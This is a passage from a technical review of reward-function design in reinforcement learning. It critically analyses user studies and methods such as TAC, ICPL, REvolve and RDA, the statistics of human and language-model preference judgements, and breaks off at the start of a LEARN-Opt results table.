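*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested TAC with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world with food and water. The practitioners saw 12 trajectories that a "domain expert" had ranked, then chose between pairs of reward functions. Each practitioner did this under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with TAC scores added, and with TAC scores and a plot of the two rankings.

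| Measure | Rewards only | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

The improvements in both measures were statistically significant. Without TAC, 55% of the 11 participants did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. Participants took about half as long with TAC, but that difference was not significant and excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

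No expert took part, however. The researchers used the task metric, the number of steps without hunger, both to compute the ranking and to decide which reward in each pair was better. The study therefore tests whether practitioners can use the score. A participant who always picked the reward with the higher TAC may have done very well. The study does not test agreement with a real expert, whose ranking might be inconsistent or reflect things the metric leaves out.

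In most pairs, one reward was also much better than the other. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the better reward ended with an average of 30 to 52 steps without hunger per episode, and those trained on the worse one with fewer than two. A reward search often has the harder task of choosing between several candidates that all work fairly well.

### Tuning and learning rewards with TAC

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements and a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, such as changes in distance and tilt, fuel use, crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips, without seeing any rewards or metrics, and picked the better clip from each pair.

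Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights to match these preferences, after studying 15 of the pairs. All of them could see the returns that their current weights gave to each clip. Six also saw the TAC score. Policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the five without TAC, and these six reported a lower workload (2.8 against 4.1). The individual results show how fragile the averages are:

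| TAC of final reward | Landed on the pad | Saw TAC while tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | No |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |

Only one person in the group without TAC produced a working reward. One more would have doubled that group's average to about 40%. The difference between the groups is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

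Tuning was slow in both groups, with an average of 44 revisions with TAC and 50 without. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, which lets a computer find the weights. TAC itself is a count that jumps when a pair changes order, so an algorithm cannot improve it in small steps. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth average:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(G₁ − G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two clips, and y is 1 if the person preferred clip 1 and −1 otherwise. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a pair has almost no influence on the next adjustment when the reward strongly favours the clip the person didn't prefer. With cross-entropy, the standard method, such pairs still have a strong influence. Levelling off protects the reward from mislabelled pairs, but it could also lead the algorithm to ignore a genuine preference that conflicts with the rest.

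In Lunar Lander, policies trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Muslimani and colleagues also learned rewards for a one-legged hopping robot from six people's ratings of its movements. Under the environment's own reward, the resulting policies had returns of 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, while policies trained directly on that reward had a return of 2,540. These returns don't measure which policy's movements the six raters would have preferred.

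Neither user study included reward functions written by a language model, but TAC would score them in the same way, since it needs only the returns.

### Rewards that rank well and train badly

The Lunar Lander table suggests that a low TAC is a useful warning. All three rewards with a TAC below 0.6 failed, while results for those above 0.6 ranged from 0% to 100%.

The environment's default reward has a TAC of only 0.62, so it agrees with the person on about 81% of pairs, yet policies trained on it landed on the pad every time. The rewards learned with Soft-TAC agree on 90% to 94% of pairs, but policies trained on them succeeded only 70% of the time. Overfitting may explain part of the learned rewards' higher TAC, since Muslimani and colleagues apparently computed it on the same pairs used for learning.

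The reward with a TAC of 0.73 came from a participant who set seven weights to zero and kept only a large bonus for landing safely. This sparse reward ranks finished recordings quite well because it separates safe landings from everything else, but it gives an untrained agent almost no guidance. TAC cannot detect this problem because it ignores potential-based shaping by design, which often makes a task learnable.

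TAC also gives every pair the same weight. The person in this study preferred a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash, because the quick one saved fuel. An agent can still learn to land from a reward that gets many such pairs of failures wrong. A mistake at the top of the ranking lowers TAC only slightly but can change what the agent learns. If a reward swaps the best two of 12 trajectories and orders the other pairs correctly, 65 of the 66 pairs agree and TAC is 0.97, although the wrong behaviour gets the highest reward.

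A reward can also disagree with preference labels and still train the desired behavior. In a racing game, the rewards that Muslimani and colleagues learned for timid driving had a TAC of about −0.27, meaning they disagreed with the labels more often than they agreed. The trained drivers were still timid, averaging 1.0 collisions compared with 4.4 under the default reward. The algorithm could change only two of the weights, and the fixed reward for progress may have kept faster, bolder drivers at the top of the ranking. The researchers also picked the most timid checkpoints for evaluation, though they did so for every reward they compared.

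### What the recordings leave out

A ranking tests a reward function only on recorded behaviour, so it can miss flaws that matter only in unusual states, such as the one in Eureka's spin penalty. PPAC has the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only within the range of the trajectories provided.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, for instance from agents at several stages of training or agents trained on different rewards. To test how many are enough, the researchers ranked 54 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty using small sets of trajectories and compared each ranking with the one from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.80 with 10 trajectories, 0.83 with 12, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. At 0.83, about one pair of reward functions in 12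 is in the wrong order. These figures come from a small grid world with error-free labels, so a robot with many joints and a human judge would probably need more trajectories. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing simulator, TAC predicted which trained agents would be preferred only when the set of preferences was large enough.

A reward search could use TAC to filter candidates. A person would rank perhaps 25 varied recordings once, and the search would discard candidates with low TAC scores before training a policy on them. After training on a surviving candidate, the researchers could add recordings of the new policy to the set, ask the person to place them in the ranking, and compute TAC again. If the score drops sharply, the agent has probably found behaviour that earns high reward but that the person does not value.

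## Human judges and simulated preferences

Ranking recordings tests the reward code. To find out whether people like the behaviour the code produces, researchers have to train a policy on the reward and show them how it behaves. Few studies of generated rewards have done this, and their panels are small, usually 10 to 20 people. Other experiments calculate the "preferences" from a task metric, which is much quicker but provides little evidence of what people want.

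### How people judge a policy

In the simplest design, a viewer watches two videos and chooses the better one. Ma and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both randomised the order of the videos, so a habit of picking the first one could not favour either method. Each vote records which video the viewer preferred, but not by how much.

A viewer can also pick the best and worst of a set, which in ICPL is six videos. Yu and colleagues count the effort in pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing the best of the five round winners takes four more, for a total of 49. In each round, the two picks show which video the viewer prefers in 9 of the 15 possible pairs, but leave the order of the middle four videos unknown.

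Ratings are another option, but they work less well than choices between two videos during a search. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) use people's votes to guide a search for reward functions. They point out that most early policies are poor and later ones much better, so raters would have to keep adjusting their scale and rescoring old videos. A choice between two videos stays valid however good later policies become.

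When a behaviour has no metric, people can judge whether each attempt succeeded. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Text2Reward* for six movements, including a back flip by a one-legged robot and a leg wave by a four-legged one. They watched 100 runs of each movement and agreed among themselves on which had succeeded. The success rates ranged from 94% to 100%. Judging many runs measures reliability, which a single pair of videos cannot do, but these judges had built the system themselves.

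### From pairs to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model turns votes on pairs into a score for each policy. It gives policy i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Researchers choose the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. If viewers pick A over B in 75% of votes, the strengths of A and B differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If viewers also pick B over C in 75% of votes, the model predicts that they will pick A over C in 90% of votes.

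Many methods that learn a reward from preferences use the same formula. They treat a trajectory's predicted return as its strength and train a neural network until the predicted probabilities fit the labels.

Elo ratings, developed for chess, put the same curve on a different scale. In Hazra and colleagues' version, every policy starts at 1500, and the expected result for A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

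where σ is a policy's rating. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. After each vote, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two new policies meet, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. A policy rated 1400 that beats one rated 1600 gains 24 points, whereas the favourite would have gained only 8 for winning.

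Because Elo processes one vote at a time, the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes at once avoids this. Neither can represent circular preferences. If viewers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength.

### ICPL with simulated preferences

Yu and colleagues released ICPL in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. GPT-4 receives each round's best and worst reward functions, training records of their components, and a second language model's description of how the best function has changed between rounds. It is instructed to build on the best function and not on the worst.

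In the first experiments, a program picked the policies with the highest and lowest task scores, without anyone watching videos. GPT-4 was given information about which policy was better, but not the scores.

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that train a neural network on preference labels. On the task of making a four-legged ant run, the best of the three scored 5.99 with 49 labels and 8.54 with 15,000, while ICPL scored 12.04. On ShadowHand, where a robot hand turns an object, none of the three scored above 0.32 even with 15,000 labels, while ICPL scored 13.23. Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30.

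Most of this advantage, though, was present before GPT-4 received any preference feedback. Without feedback, its reward functions scored 9.35 on Ant and 9.48 on ShadowHand, higher than the other methods scored with 15,000 labels. GPT-4 is given the task description and the simulator code, whereas the neural networks start with no such information.

Asking viewers to pick the worst video may also be a poor use of their time, since it accounts for 20 of the 49 comparisons. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the best reward function and its evaluation, the scores were 11.97 on Ant and 13.66 on ShadowHand, about the same as with the full method, but success on the cabinet task fell from 100% to 51%.

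### ICPL with volunteers

Yu and colleagues then recruited seven volunteers to make the choices, five for benchmark tasks and two for a new jumping task. The table shows the best benchmark score from five experiments, with the standard deviation over the five in brackets.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated preferences | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
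| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |
| Quadcopter | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.018 (0.29) |

On Ant, ICPL improved about two-thirds as much with volunteers' preferences as with simulated ones, and on ShadowHand about one-third as much. On Humanoid and AllegroHand, the results with volunteers were hardly different from those without feedback.

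Because these are maxima, the spread matters. The highest of five numbers lies between about 0.45 and 2 standard deviations above their average, which limits what the averages can be:

| Average of the five experiments | No feedback | Simulated preferences | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.7 to 8.3 | 8.7 to 11.3 | 10.4 to 11.0 |
| ShadowHand | 4.6 to 8.4 | 9.5 to 12.4 | 8.9 to 10.3 |

On both tasks, a typical experiment with volunteers was therefore clearly better than a typical one without feedback. On Ant, it may have been as good as a typical one with simulated preferences, although the best score with volunteers was lower.

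Unfortunately, the model and the scoring method also changed. The volunteers worked with GPT-4o, while the other two columns come from an older version of GPT-4. A control with GPT-4o and no feedback would show how much of the improvement came from the newer model. Each simulated experiment received the score of its highest-scoring policy, whereas each volunteer's experiment received the score of a policy the volunteer had picked.

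On the humanoid task, where the goal was to run as fast as possible, one volunteer sometimes mistook the second-best policy for the best. The six policies in the first round scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94, but the volunteer could not see these scores. The volunteer ruled out the two slowest, which mostly spun around, and saw that two others were slower than the remaining two. Those two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. In the fourth round, the volunteer again chose the second-best policy, which scored 6.36, over one that scored 6.81. The search still produced better policies, and the volunteer's choice in the last round scored 6.98.

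### Why simulated preferences are circular

To simulate a preference between two policies, a program compares their scores on the task metric F and labels policy A as preferred to policy B whenever F(A) > F(B). A search that uses these labels well will raise F, which is also the score that the researchers publish, so the result is another measurement of task success.

Tests with simulated preferences can still be informative. ICPL's simulated experiments show that a language model can improve a reward function when its only feedback is which policy did better. Eureka also gives the model the actual scores, yet it did no better than ICPL on these tasks when Yu and colleagues limited it to six candidates per round. It scored 10.86 on Ant and 11.53 on ShadowHand. Yu and colleagues regard simulated preferences as an easy first test, since a method that fails with perfect labels is unlikely to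 work with people.

Simulated labels lack the mistakes and tastes of human judges. Researchers can imitate mistakes by reversing some labels at random, such as one in ten, although real mistakes are less random. For example, the humanoid volunteer's first error came from the direction in which the robots ran, and other viewers might well make the same error. Taste is harder to imitate. If the labels are based on distance, reversing some at random will not make an upright runner win more often than an equally fast one that runs bent double.

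The volunteer experiments on benchmark tasks are also partly circular, because people made the choices but the results were scored with the task metric. A volunteer who preferred a steady runner to a slightly faster one would have lowered ICPL's score, as if that preference were a mistake. The scores in the table therefore mainly measure how well people can judge task success from a video.

### When people want more than the metric records

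Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in the jumping task, where the goal was "making a humanoid jump like a real human". The most common behaviour was a "leg-lift jump", in which the robot raises one leg and pushes off with the other. This gets it off the ground, so it would probably count as a success under a metric based on height. Yu and colleagues report that reward functions producing this behaviour improved little in later rounds and never led to a human-like jump.

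In the first round, the volunteer who guided the search passed over the leg-lift jump and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Selecting by a height metric would not have led to this choice. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off.

As a control, Yu and colleagues generated reward functions without feedback in five experiments, each with six batches of six functions. A volunteer picked the best of the resulting videos, so the control also benefited from human selection. Twenty other volunteers compared that video with ICPL's, and 17 preferred ICPL's.

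Ma and colleagues ran a similar study with the humanoid whose running style one person had corrected through written comments. With this feedback, Eureka generated only one reward function per round. They kept the comments colloquial so that writing them took no expertise. They showed 20 students two videos, one of this runner and one of a runner trained with the Eureka reward function that scored best on the task metric. A large majority preferred the runner trained with written feedback, although it was a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

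In this case, the metric and most viewers ranked the two policies in opposite orders. One example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Ma and colleagues also chose a task where they expected the metric to miss something, as Yu and colleagues did with the jump.

Text2Reward has a simpler example, in which the instruction was to make the ant robot lie down. The first policy made it lie the wrong way up for the user, who commented that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". The next reward function produced the desired pose. The original instruction didn't specify the robot's orientation, so the first policy had arguably done the task. Xie and colleagues also describe a hypothetical robot that opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door instead of the handle. A success metric would score both methods the same, even though the cabinet's owner would prefer the robot to use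 the handle.

Written feedback can also improve task success. Xie and colleagues tested it on stacking one cube on another, where the language model's first reward functions did not work reliably. When the model had seen an expert's reward for a similar task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Without such an example, the first reward functions were worse and the comments helped less. The test used only three samples each with and without the example. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. They based them only on the video and the learning curve, but they knew much more about reward functions than an ordinary user would.

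### REvolve: votes in place of the metric

REvolve uses human votes throughout its search for reward functions. Hazra and colleagues tested it on driving a car in a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions per generation, either by changing one component of an existing function or by combining components from two. After training, ten evaluators each compare 20 pairs of videos, and their votes are converted into Elo ratings. A new reward function is kept if its rating is at least the average of the group it joins. The evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives these as text. Over seven generations, the total is 112 trained policies and 1,400 comparisons.

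Hazra and colleagues justify the votes with a "chicken-and-egg" argument. A search like Eureka's needs a metric, but anyone who could write a good metric could write a good reward function just as easily. The argument is convincing for driving, where good behaviour has many aspects, but less so for opening a door. A program can easily check whether the door is open, while a reward that teaches a hand to open it is much harder to write.

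For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited evaluators who had not taken part in the search. This protects against a reward function that merely suits the first group's tastes. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings. "Automatic" means that a hand-written metric and training statistics replaced the people.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
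| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Hand-designed reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Based on the ratings, REvolve would beat the hand-designed reward in about 74% of comparisons on each task, and its own automatic version in 57% to 60%. It would beat Eureka with human feedback in 61% of comparisons for driving, 54% for the humanoid and 60% for the door.

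Some of these rating gaps are too small to rely on. On the humanoid task, one more vote for Eureka would raise its rating by 17 points and lower REvolve's by 17, erasing REvolve's 29-point lead. The human driver's 11-point lead over REvolve is even less reliable. Ratings based on few votes can also understate a real difference, because all policies start at 1500.

Hazra and colleagues also scored the policies with the hand-written metrics. On all three tasks, the searches guided by people scored higher than the automatic searches, even though the automatic searches had used those metrics to select reward functions. This is good evidence that human feedback did not simply improve style while reducing task success. It does not show that votes alone are better than a metric, because the evaluators also ticked boxes that showed GPT-4 what to fix. Hazra and colleagues could use only two random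 seeds because one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors.

### What 17 votes out of 20 can establish

Suppose viewers had no preference between the two jumping videos and each picked one at random. The probability that 17 or more of 20 would choose the ICPL video is

(1140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013

The four terms in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get 17, 18, 19 and 20 votes. Doubling the probability, to allow for an equally one-sided vote the other way, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation for the vote.

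In the sample, 85% of viewers preferred the ICPL video. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 95%. A clear majority of similar viewers would probably prefer the ICPL video too, but that majority could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly all of them.

The interval accounts for variation among viewers of these two videos, but not for variation across reward functions, training seeds or tasks. Another ICPL search might have ended with a leg-lift jump. If Yu and colleagues had shown the videos to 2,000 people and 1,700 had chosen ICPL's, the interval would shrink to about 83% to 87%, but it would still apply only to those two videos.

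Small panels can also miss real preferences. With 20 viewers, at least 15 must prefer the same video for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05. If 65% of all viewers prefer one video, a panel of 20 will reach that threshold only about a quarter of the time.

### Sampling rewards as well as viewers

A study that wants to compare two methods has to sample their reward functions as well as the viewers. Researchers would run each method's search many times, train a policy with a new seed on each final reward function, and pair the policies from the two methods at random. The uncertainty in the average share of votes is then roughly

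SE² = σ_r²/R + σ_v²/V + σ_e²/N

SE is the standard error, R is the number of independent pairs of policies, V is the number of viewers, and N is the number of votes. The three σ terms are the variation between pairs, the variation between viewers, and the remaining randomness in individual votes.

Suppose one method wins 70% of votes on average, but this share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and between viewers with one of 10. Four possible studies would then have these standard errors:

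| Design | Votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair, 20 viewers | 20 | 26 points |
| 1 pair, 1,000 viewers | 1,000 | 25 points |
| 20 pairs, each shown to a different viewer | 20 | 10 points |
| 20 pairs, all shown to 20 viewers | 400 | 6 points |

With only one pair, adding 980 viewers barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 20 votes over 20 pairs cuts it by more than half. The last design is better still because it also shows which pairs viewers disagree on.

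The obstacle is how long the searches take. An ICPL experiment with a volunteer lasts two to three days, so 20 of them would be a large project even if several ran at once. But researchers could often make better use of the policies they already have. Yu and colleagues' control for the jumping task came from five separate experiments, from which one volunteer picked a single video. Showing viewers the best video from each of the five would have required no further training.

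All 20 pairs in this design come from one task. Supporting a claim about tasks in general would also require sampling multiple tasks and reporting the results for each.

### Who judges, and what they can see

The judges in these studies are mostly students. Of the 20 people who compared the jumps, all aged 23 to 28, 15 were men and 17 were graduate students. Ma and colleagues' 20 viewers were undergraduate and graduate students with varying knowledge of reinforcement learning. Using students matters little for judging whether a jump looks human, but it matters more for driving, where an elderly passenger or a cyclist might object to something that a young viewer at a screen would not notice.

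Video also leaves out information that judges may need. Yu and colleagues excluded the four-legged robot that follows speed commands from their volunteer experiments because viewers could not tell whether it was obeying. For the hand tasks, they displayed the target orientation beside the object, and viewers could estimate success from how often the target changed. Similar overlays could show speed or commands in other tasks. Without overlays, viewers cannot see motor torque or contact forces, so a gait that would wear out a real robot may look fine.

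A short clip is also a poor test of reliability. If a policy falls in one run out of ten, a viewer who watches one run has a 90% chance of seeing no fall, and would need to watch 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one. REvolve's evaluators watched segments of 30 to 40 seconds. When Hazra and colleagues trained new policies on its driving reward in a second neighbourhood with heavier traffic, the policies scored 0.68 on the hand-written metric, not far below a human driver's 0.75. But their drives ended after an average of 135 steps, while the human completed all 1,000. A clip from the middle of a successful stretch would not show this difference.

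Finally, average ratings can hide disagreement among evaluators. If half of them always prefer a fast driver and the other half always prefer a cautious one, both policies will end up with similar Elo ratings, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. Researchers can distinguish these cases by showing each evaluator the same pair twice, with other videos in between. Evaluators with firm preferences will usually repeat their choice, while those who are guessing will repeat it only about half the time.

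If the viewers have firm but opposite preferences, no single reward function will satisfy them all, and it may be better to train separate policies for the two groups. Disagreement also limits how closely any substitute for a human judge can match the viewers' preferences. On the jumping videos, a model that always chose the majority's preference would still have disagreed with three of the 20 viewers.

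## Language and vision-language models as judges

Collecting human votes takes a long time. REvolve's evaluators made 1,400 comparisons in one search, and ICPL's volunteers waited hours between rounds. Researchers often use a language model or a vision-language model to judge the behaviour instead. A model can label thousands of trajectories, and it can judge a task that has no metric because it needs only a description of the goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Human Preferences* that experienced human judges are scarce and that complicated constraints make their judgements more prone to error. But a model's judgements are useful evidence of what people want only if people would mostly agree with them, and few studies of generated rewards have checked this.

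### Scores, comparisons and evaluation functions

The simplest approach is to give the model frames from a video and the instruction, and ask it for a score, for example from 1 to 5. Researchers can score each policy separately this way, but the model has to apply the scale consistently across videos.

Another option is to show the model two trajectories and ask which is better. Shen and colleagues did this in text, for a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. A program summarised each trajectory, including whether the agent reached the goal, how many steps it took and any key events. A language model then chose the better trajectory or called a tie. The researchers used these answers to train a small neural network that supplied the agent's reward. Agents learned the task in about 50,000 steps, less than half the number they needed with the original reward.

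Shen and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt asking that the agent drop the key exactly three times, and the trained agents nearly did. But the judge could not have discovered this requirement by itself, and the reward network already had the number of key drops as one of its three inputs. A model that judges from a summary can use only the information the summary's author chose to include.

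The third option is to have the model write an evaluation function, a program that scores recorded trajectories. The program can score any number of them without further calls to the model, and people can read its code. Unlike an ordinary reward function, it can use the whole trajectory, for example to measure how smoothly a robot moves over several seconds. It cannot use anything visible in a video but missing from the recorded data.

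### Reward Design Agent

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, use a model judge to guide the search for a reward function. They argue that Eureka's numerical feedback cannot distinguish between different failures that produce similar numbers. Their system, RDA, works as follows:

1. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that accepts images, splits the instruction into about 5 to 10 subtasks.
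2. It writes several reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each.
3. For three recorded runs of each policy, GPT-5 gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why. It bases the scores on images and on the values of the reward's components.
4. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score. GPT-5 rewrites a subtask if its wording allowed unwanted behaviour, then revises the reward code.

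Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Each search lasted five rounds, with four candidates per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench. The Eureka baseline used the same model, instructions and amount of compute, but received only numerical feedback.

For the final evaluation, a different OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rated how well each policy followed the instruction. It rated five videos per policy, four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. With three training seeds, this gave 60 ratings per task. Lee and colleagues converted the average to a number between 0 and 1, which they call the alignment rate. They measured success separately, with each benchmark's own test.

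| Benchmark | Reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ManiSkill | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ManiSkill | Hand-designed, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ManiSkill | Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| HumanoidBench | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench | Hand-designed | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On ManiSkill, RDA's lead in average success is explained by one task, plugging a charger into a socket, which only RDA learned. If RDA scored perfectly on that task and Eureka scored zero, the difference would add 0.08 to RDA's lead in the 12-task average. The actual lead is only 0.03, so Eureka would have done slightly better than RDA on the other 11 tasks taken together.

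On HumanoidBench, Eureka succeeded slightly more often, but RDA's alignment was much higher. Lee and colleagues describe the difference in alignment as a 49% improvement, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. They write in the appendix that they divide the average rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible result, yet they report 0.08 for one hand-designed reward. They probably rescaled the ratings so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1. In that case, RDA's average on the original scale was 3.8, 32% higher than Eureka's 2.9. GPT-4.1 was instructed to use 3 for "partially correct" and 4 for "mostly correct", so the difference is still substantial if its ratings are accurate.

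The alignment rate partly reflects task success as well as style. GPT-4.1 is instructed to consider whether the policy achieved the goal, and a rating of 4 requires that it did. A humanoid that pushes a box exactly as asked but stops short of the target should therefore get a lower rating. The hand-designed rewards were also at a disadvantage on HumanoidBench. The benchmark has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, which the experts who designed the rewards had never seen.

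### Delivering the package

In one HumanoidBench task, the humanoid must walk to a box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to a target. The success test checks only whether the box is within 10 centimetres of the target. RDA's policies reached a success rate of 1.0 within the first two rounds, but alignment started at 0.30 because the robot leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. Eureka's final policy, which threw the package, had an alignment of 0.28.

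GPT-5 gave the leaning robot 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box. It then rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and changed the reward code. In condensed notation, the new code includes:

```
hand     = exp(-5 * d) * behind
both     = min(left, right)
forward  = (1 - exp(-speed)) * both
progress = exp(-distance_to_goal) * both
```

Here `d` is the distance in metres from a hand to the centre of the box's rear face, and `behind` is close to 1 when the hand is on the correct side. The code computes the hand score for each hand to get `left` and `right`. If one hand scores 1 and the other 0, their average is 0.5 but their minimum is 0. The new code multiplies the rewards for speed and progress by this minimum, so a robot that pushes with its torso while its hands are far from the box gets almost no reward for either.

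Further revisions raised alignment to 0.68 by the end of the search. This is a large improvement, but it corresponds to a rating of about 3.7, so GPT-4.1 still found faults in many of the videos.

A description such as "bilateral contact" also needs checking against the code, because the hand score measures distance from the box's centre rather than contact. A hand resting on the box 20 centimetres from the centre scores about 0.36, while one hovering 5 centimetres behind the centre scores about 0.78. Hands placed a natural distance apart on the box therefore score lower than hands held close together without touching it.

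GPT-5 receives the reward values alongside the images, with instructions to use them when scoring each subtask. It cited low hand-contact values as evidence of weak contact, but hands placed far apart would also have produced low values. A mistake in the reward code can therefore mislead GPT-5, which is supposed to find such mistakes.

A model's written diagnosis of a failure can be useful. In the charger task, an early policy carried the charger to the socket and then hovered there. GPT-5 pointed out that the position reward had levelled off, so pushing further added little reward. The revised reward included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre.

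### What the visual analysis adds

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of RDA on the package and charger tasks by adding them to Eureka one at a time:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus training that continues from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus visual analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Visual analysis accounts for most of the improvement in both measures, while splitting the task into subtasks mainly improves success. However, the visual analysis in RDA both gives GPT-5 an explanation of what went wrong and determines which candidate is kept. Testing a version of Eureka that selected candidates by visual score but received no written explanation would show how much each use contributes.

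RDA also performed better with more candidates per round. With one candidate, it reached an alignment of 0.46 and a success rate of 0.20; with two, 0.58 and 0.51; and with eight, 0.84 and 1.00. RDA therefore still needed to train many policies, even with good visual feedback. These results come from two tasks on which RDA had a clear advantage over Eureka, so the effect of adding candidates is probably smaller on the other 14.

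### Two judges from one developer

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings to reduce the bias that could arise if GPT-5 graded its own work. This is better than using one model throughout, but OpenAI developed both models, and they may misjudge the same videos in the same way. For example, both might overrate a robot whose hands are near the box but not touching it. RDA's search would then favour policies that produce this behaviour, and GPT-4.1 would give them high final ratings.

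For example, suppose the candidates' true quality and GPT-5's errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the winner leads the average by 20 points on GPT-5's score, its expected true lead is 10 points. A judge with independent errors would also give it a lead of 10 on average. But if GPT-4.1 shares half the variance of GPT-5's errors, its scores will show a lead of 15 on average, a third of which is error shared with GPT-5.

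Repeating the ratings does not solve this problem. Averaging four ratings of the same video reduces random variation, but a consistent mistake appears in all four.

The comparison with Eureka is also uneven, because RDA chooses its reward functions by a score that resembles the alignment rate and Eureka does not. Eureka had a similar advantage in the comparisons with hand-designed rewards, because it selected its reward functions by the task metric.

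Lee and colleagues report no human ratings of these policies, so the size of the shared error is unknown. The best evidence that does not depend on GPT-4.1 is the published image sequence in which Eureka's humanoid throws the package and RDA's pushes it. The images show that RDA corrected a real fault in one task, but they cannot confirm the average improvement across all four tasks.

### LEARN-Opt: a model invents the metric

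Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, use the language model to choose what to measure. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot and the goal, but no task metric or simulator code. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a measurement, and writes one program to compute it and another to rank the candidate reward functions. The system repeats this process to create three "analysers", which vote on the best reward function in each round.

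Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. Each search trained 40 candidates. They trained the final reward functions again on four new seeds and scored the policies with ordinary task metrics, which LEARN-Opt had not used in its search:

| Task | Hand-designed | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 | LEARN-Opt, average | Eureka, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
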